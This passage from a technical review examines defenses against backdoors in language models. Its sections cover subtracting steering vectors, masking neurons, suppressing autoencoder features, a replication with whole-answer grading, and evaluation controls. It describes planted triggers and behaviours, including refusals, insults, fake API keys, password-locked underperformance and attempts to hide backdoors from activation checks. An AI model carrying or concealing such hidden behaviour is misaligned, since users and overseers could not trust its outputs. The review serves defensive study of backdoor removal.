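Subtracting the backdoor vector may harm performance on clean prompts. The vector is a sum of average outputs on triggered prompts, not a difference between triggered and clean ones, so it also includes whatever those heads normally write. Suppose the heads' combined output has the same averages as in the earlier two-entry example, (5, 2) on triggered prompts and (1, 2) on clean ones. Subtracting the mean difference, (4, 0), moves the clean average to (−3, 2). Subtracting the backdoor vector, (5, 2), moves it to (−4, 0), which erases the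 second entry even though the trigger never affected it.

For the refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the response contained the exact text "I am sorry. I cannot help with that," so gibberish would count as a successful defense. For the jailbreak backdoor, they counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase, so gibberish would usually count as a successful attack. A total breakdown of the model is therefore unlikely to explain the 0.39% result, but the model could now be refusing everything, including harmless requests.

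The work later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. The new abstract repeats the claims about suppression but mentions no test of the model's usefulness. A replication, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, suggests that this omission matters, because a technique that looked 95% effective by attack success rate was only 46% effective on a stricter measure.

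### Switching off components and checking the damage

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of a related defense, which switches off parts of the model instead of subtracting a vector. We therefore can't use the results to estimate the side effects of subtracting the backdoor vector, but they do show what a fuller evaluation can reveal.

SafeSeek learns a mask that turns each neuron in the attention modules and MLPs on or off. Training rewards masks that keep the model's normal answers to clean prompts, produce normal answers to triggered prompts, and leave as many neurons on as possible. It uses only 100 examples.

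In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a refusal backdoor, switching off 0.42% of the neurons cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 68.8% to 67.2% on MMLU. The model's answers to clean prompts changed more. Their word overlap with the reference answers fell from 80.2% to 72.1% on one set of questions, although it hardly moved on a second set. A defender who looked only at the benchmark scores would have missed this change, but word overlap doesn't show whether the new answers were worse.

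ASR can be misleading by itself. SafeSeek normally forces the mask to be strictly on or off during training. In another run without this requirement, the ASR was again 0%, but the model had stopped producing the refusal because it no longer worked. Its GSM8K accuracy was also 0%, and its MMLU accuracy was 25.9%, about what random guessing would give on four-option questions.

The failed mask switched off only 0.10% of the neurons, fewer than the successful one, so the number of components removed is a poor predictor of the damage. The length of a steering vector is probably a poor predictor too, since a short vector along an important direction could do more harm than a long one along a direction the model rarely uses.

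### Suppressing single features

A backdoor direction can mix several things together, which is one reason removing it can worsen behavior on clean prompts. In principle, the separate features of a sparse autoencoder let the defender remove a smaller piece. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*.

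They first ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one and looked for the features whose strength differed most. They did this for three backdoors and kept the five features that ranked in the top ten for at least two. This step requires a clean copy of the model.

Mahmoud and colleagues steered along one feature at a time, subtracting a multiple of its direction to suppress it or adding one to amplify it. They list autoencoders for layers 9, 18 and 27 of Qwen3-8B, but don't specify which layer they steered or how strongly.

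They also tested a mean-difference direction, because the shared mechanism might have been an artifact of the autoencoder if only the five features had worked. The table gives the reduction in ASR on triggered prompts for two of the features, the best of the five on each backdoor, and the mean difference.

| Backdoor | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Best of five features | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
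| Jailbreak | 89% | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| Fixed message, "We are watching you" | 97% | 8% | 100% | 62% |
| Refusal | 100% | 44% | 100% | 77% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 79% | 81% | 39% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 5% | 42% | 42% | 2% |
| Password lock | 0% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

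A single feature can remove one backdoor completely and have no effect on another. Feature 25828, for example, eliminated the refusals but did not affect the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

The password lock is unusual because its trigger restores normal behavior. The model refuses to help until the prompt contains the password, so triggered prompts produce no harmful behavior to suppress. Amplifying a feature on prompts without the password unlocked the model in up to 100% of cases. A defender who assumed that removing a backdoor always means subtracting a feature would have steered this model in the wrong direction.

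Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the features give more precise control than the mean difference, but the comparison isn't quite even. They took the mean-difference direction from a single backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others, which tests whether the direction transfers, not how well it works on the backdoor it came from. They also tested five features against only one mean-difference direction, which gave the features more chances to do well. Averaged over the six backdoors other than the password lock, features 25828 and 33881 each cut the ASR by about 60%, compared with 43% for the mean difference and 18 to 42% for the other three features.

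Another direction, computed without any trigger, came from yes/no questions such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" It was the difference in activations between the answers expected of an aligned model and those expected of a misaligned one. Subtracting it cut the ASR by at most 44%, and by less than 5% on three of the six backdoors with results. But adding it to clean prompts produced the target behavior 99 to 100% of the time for three backdoors. A direction that reliably sets off a backdoor can therefore be of little use for stopping it. This may help explain why the sleeper agent was hard to steer with general vectors, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

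The shared features don't work on every kind of backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israel, and it then favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions that mentioned that year. None of the five shared features reliably reduced this bias, and the only two features that did were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

Mahmoud and colleagues do not report how suppressing any of these features affects behavior on clean prompts. They ran MMLU only on models in which they had blocked the features during fine-tuning. Suppressing feature 25828 removed the refusal backdoor, and amplifying it on clean prompts produced refusals 39% of the time. The feature may therefore carry some of the model's ordinary refusal behavior, in which case suppressing it on every prompt could make the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

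They describe steering as mainly a diagnostic tool for finding what causes a behavior, not a defense ready to deploy. That seems right, since testing causation only requires steering to switch the backdoor on and off.

### Steering without a clean model or extra data

Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, try to avoid needing a clean reference model or a separate safety dataset. Their method, CS-ADS, splits activations into parts by comparing relatively benign settings with relatively poisoned ones. The idea is that two pairs of prompts can contain the same benign content in different proportions, even if the backdoor affects both pairs about equally.

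A simplified case shows why this could work. Let $g$ be the benign content and $b$ the contribution of the backdoor, and suppose two activations are

$$x_1 = g + 2b, \qquad x_2 = 0.5g + 2b$$

Their difference is $0.5g$, because the backdoor part cancels. Subtracting twice this difference from $x_1$ leaves $2b$, which the defender can use for steering. The defender can therefore isolate the backdoor even though every activation in this example contains it.

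It is hard to know how much to subtract. If the defender subtracted the difference once instead of twice, the result would be $0.5g + 2b$. Steering with that vector would remove some of the benign content along with the backdoor, including on clean prompts. Real activations are also unlikely to split so neatly into two parts.

Zhong and colleagues report that CS-ADS defends effectively against several recent attacks and can do better than steering with vectors from contrasting datasets. Their abstract gives no figures for clean prompts, so it doesn't show that the decomposition keeps benign content out of the steering vector.

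### Where and how hard to steer

The best evidence on layers is the sweep of Llama-2-7B by Yu and colleagues, which favors the early and middle layers. The weak effect after layer 27 has at least two possible explanations. The model may have already turned the backdoor signal into a choice of words by then, so removing the signal comes too late. Or the vector may be too small to matter, because the residual stream usually gets longer with depth as each layer adds to it. Subtracting a vector of length 10 is a large change when the activations have length 20, but a small one when they have length 100.

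Testing a fixed vector at different layers therefore also changes its relative strength. To separate the effects of layer and strength, a defender would need to scale the vector at each layer, for example to match the size of the gap between the average triggered and clean activations there. Yu and colleagues used the vector at its original length, so their results don't show whether a stronger edit would have worked in the late layers.

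The sweep also ranks layers only by how well steering suppresses the backdoor, and the best layer by that measure may not be the one where steering harms clean behavior least. Kim and colleagues found that permanent weight edits harmed clean behavior more when the edited range included the earliest layers than when it began at layer 12. If runtime steering behaves similarly, a middle layer could be a better choice than layer 3 or 5, even when all of them can control the backdoor. None of these studies measured both suppression and clean behavior layer by layer.

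Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues also treat the choice of layer as important. They learned to translate activations from the "steerable layers" of one backdoored model to those of another in the same family, and 96% of the steering vectors transferred. The translated activations scored above 3.5 out of 5 for preserving language modeling. This score measures the quality of the translation, not how much steering away from a backdoor harms the model.

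There is even less evidence on steering strength. The sleeper-agent project tried three settings, and none clearly worked. Its results suggest that a defender can't make up for a poor direction by increasing the strength, because the model may lose coherence before the backdoor disappears. A better direction might need less strength, but no one in these experiments has plotted both suppression and damage to clean behavior against strength for the same vector.

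We therefore can't recommend a particular layer or strength for a new model. A defender would have to test combinations of the two on both triggered and clean prompts. Among the settings that suppress the backdoor well enough, the defender could pick the one that changes clean behavior least, and would then have to test it on new prompts. When the trigger is known, Kim and colleagues favor editing the weights layer by layer instead of relying only on changes at runtime.

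## A replication that graded whole answers, and what each metric detects

In 2026, a participant in an AI safety course repeated part of the work of Yu and colleagues and graded the models' whole answers instead of searching them for a fixed phrase. The attack success rates (ASRs) were close to the original ones, but most of the answers that had been counted as cured were still refusals or poor in some other way.

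### How the replication worked

The replicator used the code that Yu and colleagues shared to plant the refusal backdoor, triggered by "Current year: 2024", in the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The replicator then tried both original defenses: zeroing the outputs of the highest-ranked attention heads, and subtracting the backdoor vector made from those heads' average outputs. According to the replicator, the original tests reused prompts from the backdoor's training data, while the replication used 256 new prompts from the same source, the Alpaca instruction set.

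A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, put each answer into one of four categories:

- Good: an appropriate and accurate answer.
- Strange: an appropriate answer with something irrelevant added, or with small typos.
- Wrong: an answer that contains a falsehood, misses the question or breaks an instruction.
- Refused: a refusal or an excuse for not answering.

To check this judge, the replicator labeled 280 answers by hand, and the judge's labels matched on 256 of them (91.4%). The replicator then reviewed the 24 disagreements with access to the judge's reasoning, and decided that the judge was wrong in 13 and the human label in 11. That puts the judge's accuracy at 95.4%, although this figure relies on one person's revised judgments and assumes that the labels were correct whenever they matched.

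### The changed results

With 32 heads set to zero in Llama-2, the ASR on the new prompts was 65%, close to the original 70%. But the model still refused about 99% of the prompts under the four-way grading, so the defense worked about 1% of the time, rather than about 30% as it had seemed to. In 58 of the 256 answers, the model wrote a variation of "We are sorry", which the search for "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" did not count.

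Vector subtraction had a similar problem. In Llama-2, the ASR was lowest, under 5%, when the replicator subtracted the vector at layer 20. At that layer, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." The attack had still succeeded in these cases, but the ASR counted them as successful defenses because the answers left out the words "I am".

One possible reason is that the subtraction changes only the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. The edit may have disturbed that first word without removing the tendency to refuse. The replicator did not test this explanation.

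The best layer also depended on the metric, and a defender who chose it by ASR would have picked one of the worse ones. Llama-2 gave the most good answers with the vector subtracted at layer 11. Compared with layer 20, it gave about ten times as many good answers and refused less than half as often.

### Behavioral attack success rate

To put the two kinds of result on the same scale, the replicator defined a behavioral attack success rate (BASR):

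$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}$$

$G_{\text{after}}$ is the share of triggered prompts that get a good answer after the defense, and $G_{\text{expected}}$ is the share expected from the same model without the trigger. The division matters because even the clean answers were often poor. Llama-2 gave good answers to only 65.63% of prompts without the trigger, so no defense could fairly be expected to reach 100%.

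After subtraction at layer 11, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts. Its BASR was therefore 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%. Before the defense it was 100%, so subtracting the vector removed a little under half of the backdoor's effect.

| Model | Good answers after subtraction | Expected good answers | BASR before | BASR after | Fall in BASR | Fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
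| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.5% | 65.6% | 100% | 53.6% | 46 points | 95 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 73.8% | 99.5% | 72.0% | 28 points | 75 points |

The last two columns use the best layer for each metric, so they don't show how far apart the two measures of attack success can be at layer 20. If layer 11 gave ten times as many good answers as layer 20, then the edit at layer 20 gave good answers about 3% of the time, with a BASR of about 95%.

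BASR can't separate a backdoor that survived from damage that the defense caused, because it compares the defended model with the undefended one. A vector that ruined every answer would give a BASR of 100%, even if the trigger no longer had any effect. To tell the two apart, the replicator would have had to subtract the vector on clean prompts too. If only 30% of those answers were good, the vector would be causing all the harm and the trigger none, whereas if 66% were still good, the remaining failures would come from the trigger.

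The replication did not include that test. Its clean-prompt tests covered only the removal of heads, so the effect of subtracting the backdoor vector on clean behavior is still unmeasured.

### Removing heads on clean prompts

Removing heads made both models worse on clean prompts, and no setting weakened the backdoor without doing this harm. As the replicator set more heads to zero, both models gave more wrong answers and began to refuse harmless requests. Qwen got worse on clean prompts from two heads onward, but its ASR on triggered prompts was still 99% with two heads removed and fell only with four, to 84%. In Llama-2, removing fewer than 32 heads had no effect on the backdoor, and removing 32 also made the clean answers worse.

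In one small exception, removing a single head from Qwen slightly improved its clean answers. Training in the backdoor had made those answers worse, and the replicator suggested, with low confidence, that this head accounted for some of that decline.

Part of the harm may come from replacing each head's output with zero. This erases whatever the head usually contributes, just as projection erases an activation's usual component along a direction. The replicator proposed using each head's average output instead, but has not tried it.

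### How far to trust the replication

Chance is unlikely to explain the main result. With 256 prompts, the random error on a rate of 30% is about three percentage points, far less than the gap between the two metrics. The replicator chose the best layer on the same prompts used to report the result, but this would make the defense look better than it is.

The main uncertainty is how widely the result applies, since it comes from one person's forum post about two 7-billion-parameter models, released in 2023 and 2024, and one backdoor. An exact-phrase test is also particularly unsuited to a backdoor that produces a fixed refusal, because a model can refuse in so many ways. The mislabeling backdoor that Yu and colleagues studied has only four possible answers, so an exact match should miss much less. I would not discount their other results by the same amount.

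The basic objection predates the replication. An ICLR 2026 reviewer had already written that reducing ASR to zero is trivial if usability doesn't matter. ICLR rejected the work, and ICML later accepted it.

### What the usual metrics detect

A defender has to choose metrics for both triggered and clean prompts. Most of the evidence on what these metrics miss comes from work on jailbreaks, steering and model compression, but the same measurement problems apply to backdoor removal.

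| Metric | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-phrase or keyword ASR | The expected wording on triggered prompts | Rewordings, and whether the new answer is any good |
| ATR | The target response on clean prompts | Any other change on clean prompts |
| Multiple-choice benchmarks | Lost knowledge, total breakdown | Problems in longer answers, lost refusal |
| Generated-answer benchmarks | Broken reasoning or text | Changes in tone, refusal or safety |
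| Instruction-following tests | Failure to meet checkable requirements | Errors of content |
| Perplexity | Improbable or garbled text | Repetition, confident errors |
| KL divergence on clean responses | Changed next-token probabilities | Whether the change is harmful |
| Judged helpfulness | Wrong, odd or unhelpful answers | Anything the judge overlooks |
| Over-refusal tests | Refusals of harmless requests | Compliance with harmful ones |

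### Keyword searches and accidental triggering

An exact-phrase search can fail because of a small difference in spelling. Yu and colleagues write "cannot" in the refusal when they define the ASR, but "can not" in their example of a poisoned response. A strict search for the wrong spelling would have missed the backdoor, but the undefended attack scored 100%, so their code presumably allowed for the difference.

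A keyword list, such as the refusal phrases used to score jailbreaks, is broader but still crude. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares this method with a trained classifier and a Qwen3 model used as a judge. For attacks on Llama 2 in languages with little training data, the success rate was 92% with the keyword list, 50% with the classifier and 2% with the Qwen3 judge. Which method is stricter depends on the attack. For DeepInception, which hides requests in fiction, the classifier found no successes and the Qwen3 judge found 30%. Without human labels for the same answers, we can't know which method is more accurate.

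The accidental trigger rate (ATR) applies the same kind of search to clean prompts, so it has the same problem with wording. It also needs a baseline. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an ATR of 18% for a jailbreak backdoor in the model LLaDA-8B, but that was the model's ordinary rate of compliance.

A model can have a low ATR and still be badly damaged. When Kim and colleagues applied CROW, a defense based on fine-tuning, to Gemma, the average ATR fell from 1.25% to 0.25%, but the model lost 14.8% of its benchmark performance.

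### Benchmarks

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in at most four tokens each, and only the first A, B, C or D counted. Removing the refusal direction changed the scores of six models by at most 2.1 points, and four of the scores went up. This is good evidence that the models kept their knowledge, but it also means that a defender who had removed refusal by accident would find almost no sign of it in the MMLU scores.

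The same is true of some tests that ask for short written answers. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by less than 5%, while jailbreaks became more successful.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases, and accuracy was identical in 145. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the questions had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) recommended reporting these changes, called "flips", because compressed models with similar accuracy could be much worse at writing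 free-form answers.

GSM8K, the set of school math problems, is harder for a damaged model to pass because the model must write out several steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. But the test checks only the final number. Instruction-following tests such as IFEval use a program to check requirements like length or format, so a model can pass with a false answer of the right length.

### Perplexity

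Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens, where the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. The perplexity is 5 if every token has a probability of 0.2, but only about 1.1 if the model is stuck in a loop and every repeated token has a probability of 0.9.

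In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a Qwen model steered toward formal language repeated "singular and singularly" over and over, yet the perplexity of its text was only 1.15 times that of unsteered text. At a lower steering strength the ratio was 0.72, which looks like an improvement. The experiment's rule for discarding broken text applied only when perplexity rose more than tenfold.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows mathematically that a less accurate model can have a lower, and therefore better, perplexity if it is more confident. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten, but on the tenth gives it 0.3 and a wrong token 0.7. Its perplexity is about 1.14. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 every time, so its top choice is always right, but its perplexity is about 1.67.

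The choice of text matters too. *BackFlush* (2026), a backdoor defense paper, measures the model's usefulness by its accuracy on clean samples and its perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A model could become much worse at math, or stop refusing harmful requests, and still predict children's stories almost as well as before.

### KL divergence

KL divergence is more sensitive than a benchmark because it registers changes in probability even when the answer stays the same. But two changes with the same KL divergence can have opposite effects on accuracy. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), two methods of pruning (setting some of a model's weights to zero) each moved Gemma-3-4B by 0.10 nats on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of its token choices. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised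 it by 4.8.

Averaging over tokens can also hide an important change. Suppose the undefended model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first word of a 100-token refusal, and the defense lowers this to 0.1 in favor of a word that begins a harmful answer. The divergence at that token is about 1.76 nats. If nothing else changes, the average is less than 0.02 nats, even though the model will now usually comply. The later tokens may well look unchanged, because the calculation feeds the defended model the original refusal instead of letting it generate its own continuation.

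The results from Kim and colleagues include a case in which KL divergence and benchmarks both missed a large difference in safety. They removed the "BadMagic" insult backdoor from Gemma twice, once with their full method and once without its protection for refusal:

| | Full method | No protection for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, nats per token | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Relative capability loss | 0.21% | 0.26% |
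| Rise in harmful-response rate | 5.8 points | 14.0 points |

Benchmarks and KL divergence can also give conflicting results. Fine-tuning Gemma on ordinary clean examples raised its average benchmark performance by 0.8%, but shifted its probabilities by 0.54 nats per token, compared with 0.03 for the full method. That shift might be acceptable to a defender who wants a capable model, but not to one who wants the same model without the backdoor.

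### Judged answers and refusals

Tests with a judge come closest to what users notice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses two. In MT-Bench, a judge model scores answers in 80 conversations from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers with the same model's unsteered answers, so a win rate below 50% means steering made the answers worse. One method of steering Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty lowered its results on both tests and took 16 points off its MMLU score. The method was supposed to act only on text below an honesty threshold, but ordinary text fell below it too.

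Judges also make mistakes, and some count too many harmful answers while others count too few. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Recall divided by precision is the number of flagged answers relative to the number of harmful ones. For a classifier trained for this task, that ratio is 0.974/0.835, so the classifier counted about 17% too many. Three general chat models had recall between 0.06 and 0.65 and precision of at least 0.81, so each counted at least about 20% too few. It is therefore worth checking the judge against human labels, as the replicator did, and the check has to cover the kind of answer that the defense produces.

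Over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request that sounds dangerous, needs its own test. An example is refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Removing heads made the models in the replication refuse more harmless requests, but a test of only harmful requests would have shown no change or even an improvement.

Testing both kinds of request may still not be enough. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tried to reduce over-refusal without losing proper refusal. One of their methods removes a direction for false refusals after making it orthogonal to the direction for proper ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method raised compliance on a hard set of harmless requests from 43% to 100%. MMLU and GSM8K each changed by at most two points, and the share of safe responses to plainly worded harmful requests fell only from 97% to 94%. With jailbreak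 text in front of the same harmful requests, the method lowered that share from 55% to 30%.

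## Control experiments that separate targeted suppression from general damage

An ASR of 0% can mean that the model no longer works, as the failed SafeSeek mask showed. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) report another case in *ToxScreen*, where no defense was applied. They built about 800 backdoored models and tried to hide some of the backdoors by training the model to keep its activations on clean prompts close to the original ones. This training broke Llama-3.1-8B. Its ASR was about 0 to 1%, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, was 25%, which is chance level, compared with about 78% after ordinary fine-tuning.

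Damage can also raise the ASR. When Hughes and colleagues pruned 90% of their models, MMLU scores fell to chance, but the ASR of a backdoor that makes answers strongly negative rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%. They concluded that the backdoor had survived and sometimes grown stronger. The language model judging the answers may instead have misclassified broken text as negative.

Safety classifiers can disagree about broken text. Dang and Ngo ran two standard ones on the same 120 answers in which Gemma-2-9B had collapsed into repetition. One labeled 1.7% of the answers harmful and the other 98.3%. In a test of a jailbreak backdoor, a ruined model would therefore look almost entirely safe or almost entirely harmful, depending on which classifier was used.

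A test that needs little compute catches many of these cases. Dang and Ngo count an answer as degenerate if it is at least 200 bytes long and a standard compression program shrinks it to less than a fifth of its length. This catches repetitive text, which compresses very well, but would miss a jumble of random word fragments or a fluent answer to the wrong question, because neither compresses that much.

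### Random directions of equal size

If removing a direction changes a model's behavior, the cause could be that particular direction, or it could be that any push of the same size would have done the same. Kim and colleagues tested this for refusal. They took 128 harmful requests that a backdoored Gemma-3-4B had refused, and projected out its main refusal direction $r$ at layer 17. For comparison, they moved each activation just as far along a random direction $q$:

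$$h' = h - q\,(r\cdot h)$$

Here $q$ is a unit vector orthogonal to the refusal directions. Projecting out $q$ itself would have been a much weaker control. The cosine between an activation and a random direction is typically only about 0.02, so this would move the activation by about 2% of its length. If the component along $r$ were 20% of the activation's length, projecting out $r$ would move it ten times as far.

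Without any edit, Gemma refused 95.3% of the requests and Qwen3-4B refused 96.1%. The same test was run on both models, then repeated with a set of four refusal directions.

| Directions removed | Refusal rate afterwards | Refusal rate after three random edits of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, main direction | 48.4% | 72.7%, 85.9%, 92.2% |
| Gemma, all four | 18.0% | 56.3%, 81.3%, 72.7% |
| Qwen, main direction | 69.5% | 86.7%, 82.8%, 85.2% |
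| Qwen, all four | 43.8% | 79.7%, 81.3%, 72.7% |

Removing Gemma's main refusal direction cut refusal by 47 points compared with the untouched model. The random edits also cut it, by 12 points on average, so only about 35 points seem to depend on the choice of direction. For Qwen, refusal fell by 27 points, and the random edits account for 11 of them, or about two fifths. The random edits are a better baseline than the untouched model because they include whatever harm comes from disturbing the activations at all.

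*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness with steering. Adding a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1 and 13% (2 to 27% in the paper's first version). Refusal seems easy to disrupt by accident, so if removing a backdoor direction weakens refusal, a defender can't assume that the direction overlaps with refusal.

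With only three random directions for comparison, the refusal direction would have the largest effect of the four a quarter of the time even if it were no different from a random one. The size of the gap is better evidence than the ranking, and the result holds in both models.

A larger problem here is that Kim and colleagues applied this control to the refusal directions, not the backdoor direction. The closest equivalent for a backdoor is Yu and colleagues' comparison with vectors from random attention heads, which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only slightly.

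### How random controls can mislead

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, show how much the outcome of a random control can depend on which directions are drawn. Their models describe images, and the trigger is a change to the picture. Their method finds the few directions of weight change from fine-tuning that a clean fine-tune lacks, and removes them. This brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for all six attacks in the comparison. As a control, they removed the same number of directions, chosen at random from the ten largest.

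The random removals left an ASR anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the draw. For one attack, TrojVLM, the mean over five draws was 60% with a standard deviation of 49 points, which is what we'd get if three draws had no effect and two removed the backdoor completely. The results probably varied this much because the draws came from a space of only ten dimensions, so a random choice of five dimensions could easily include much of the backdoor. A defender who tried a single draw could have concluded either that random removal has no effect or that it removes the backdoor.

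Yang and colleagues also removed the directions that the backdoored model shared most closely with a clean fine-tune. This should have damaged the model's ordinary skills and left the backdoor intact. Some of the backdoor survived in four of the six attacks. In the other two, the ASR fell to 0%, but the score for ordinary captions dropped by about 11 points, from 121 to 110 and from 127 to 116. Targeted removal left those scores at 126 and 125. So general damage can eliminate a working backdoor, and the ASR alone wouldn't have distinguished it from targeted removal.

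A random control is also uninformative if it has no effect on the model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), projecting out a fitted direction reduced an unwanted behavior from 21 of 50 answers to 9, while projecting out a random direction left it at 19. The random edit still changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers, so it did have an effect. But this doesn't show that the two edits were equally large, because even a small edit can change one word and therefore every word after it.

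For permanent edits, a random direction can match the real one on a summary score while having a different effect. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* measures the gap between how often a model claims answers it wrote unaided and how often it claims answers whose opening words someone else supplied. In the unedited Qwen3-14B, these rates were 83.9% and 42.1%. Editing the weights to remove the refusal direction changed them to 74.1% and 73.6%, while random edits changed them to 84.8% and 87.6%. Both kinds of edit closed the gap, but only the refusal edit lowered the rate for unaided answers.

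The tools used for an edit also need a control. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models with a harmless backdoor that makes them continue English text in French or German. To switch off a feature of a sparse autoencoder, they replaced the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus that feature. The reconstruction is imperfect and can stop the backdoor even when no feature is removed. They therefore measured each effect relative to the full reconstruction, and counted a run only if the model still switched languages on at least half of the triggered prompts when using that reconstruction.

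### Recovering the ordinary answer

General damage can remove a bad answer, but it rarely produces the right one. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tests this on 72 altered prompts that a model had answered wrongly. Moving each prompt's activation halfway towards the activation of its clean version corrected 51.4% of the answers. Random moves of the same length corrected 2.8%, and random moves at right angles to the correction corrected 1.6%. Each prompt had its own correction, so this doesn't show that a single shared direction would work, which a backdoor defense requires.

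A defense should therefore get credit for recovering the ordinary answer. The standard should be the backdoored model's own clean answers, as in the replication that graded whole answers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger deleted, so the two sets have the same topics and phrasing.

The same idea gives a direct measure of recovery. Let $x$ be a clean prompt, $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger, and $y$ the undefended model's answer to $x$. At each token $i$ of that answer, we could calculate

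$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{undefended}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<i})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{defended}}(\cdot\mid \tau(x), y_{<i})\big)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. A low average would mean that the defended model treats the triggered prompt much as the undefended one treats the clean prompt. Kim and colleagues state this as their goal, but the KL divergence they report for triggered prompts measures something else. They compare the two models on the same triggered prompt, using the response that the backdoored model wrote. It therefore measures how far the defense moved the model away from the attack, and not where the model ended up.

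These figures still help show how selective a defense is. With the "BadMagic" insult backdoor in Gemma, the edit by Kim and colleagues moved the next-token probabilities by 4.47 nats per token on triggered prompts and 0.05 on clean ones, a ratio of about 90. CROW, the fine-tuning defense that greatly lowered Gemma's benchmark performance, moved them by 2.59 and 0.97, a ratio of less than 3. Both reduced the ASR to 3% or less, but CROW also substantially changed the model's predictions on clean prompts.

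A high divergence on triggered prompts doesn't show that the defended model has recovered, though. The backdoored model is nearly certain of each word of "You are stupid!", so the divergence is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability the defended model gives those words. For the year-triggered insult in Qwen, the divergence was 13.4 nats per token. A ruined model that gave equal probability to all of Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would score nearly as high, at about 11.9.

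Kim and colleagues also plotted activations in the late layers of Gemma before and after the edit, with the backdoor direction on one axis and the refusal directions on the other. For the refusal backdoor, triggered prompts were as far along the refusal axis as harmful requests before the edit. After it, they were indistinguishable from clean prompts, while harmful requests kept their refusal component. For the insult backdoor, triggered activations returned to the clean position along the backdoor direction but stayed somewhat above it on the refusal axis.

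The match along the backdoor direction is weak evidence, because the edit is designed to remove that component. The fall along the refusal axis is more informative. The edit protects refusal directions, so the triggered prompts probably lost their refusal component because the backdoor no longer caused it. But these two axes leave out nearly all of the activation, so a damaged model could look normal on both. Plotting the full distance between each triggered activation and its clean counterpart would help.

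### Decoding the direction

Another way to check a direction is to see which words it promotes, as Kim and colleagues did for the insult backdoor. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change along the direction would alter the activation at the last layer, on average, and converts that into a score for every token. They also applied it to the refusal backdoor and to a third one, which inserts a line with a fake API key (a password that programs use) into code. These are some of the highest-scoring words:

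| Direction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Insult backdoor | stupid, idiots, Bad | stupid, bad, idiot |
| Refusal backdoor | bad, horrible, terrible, Sorry | assistant, sorry, apologize |
| API-key backdoor | Bad, KEY, MAGIC, PRIVATE | KEY, TOKEN, SECRET |
| Random | ratios, means, Fruit | newInstance, deal, overlapping |

Most of the real directions clearly match their attacks, and the random ones match nothing. The match is least clear for Gemma's refusal backdoor. Apart from "Sorry", its top six words are all variations on "bad", which may come from the trigger word "BadMagic" rather than the refusal. If so, removing the direction could also make it harder for the model to use ordinary negative words on clean prompts, but nobody has tested this.

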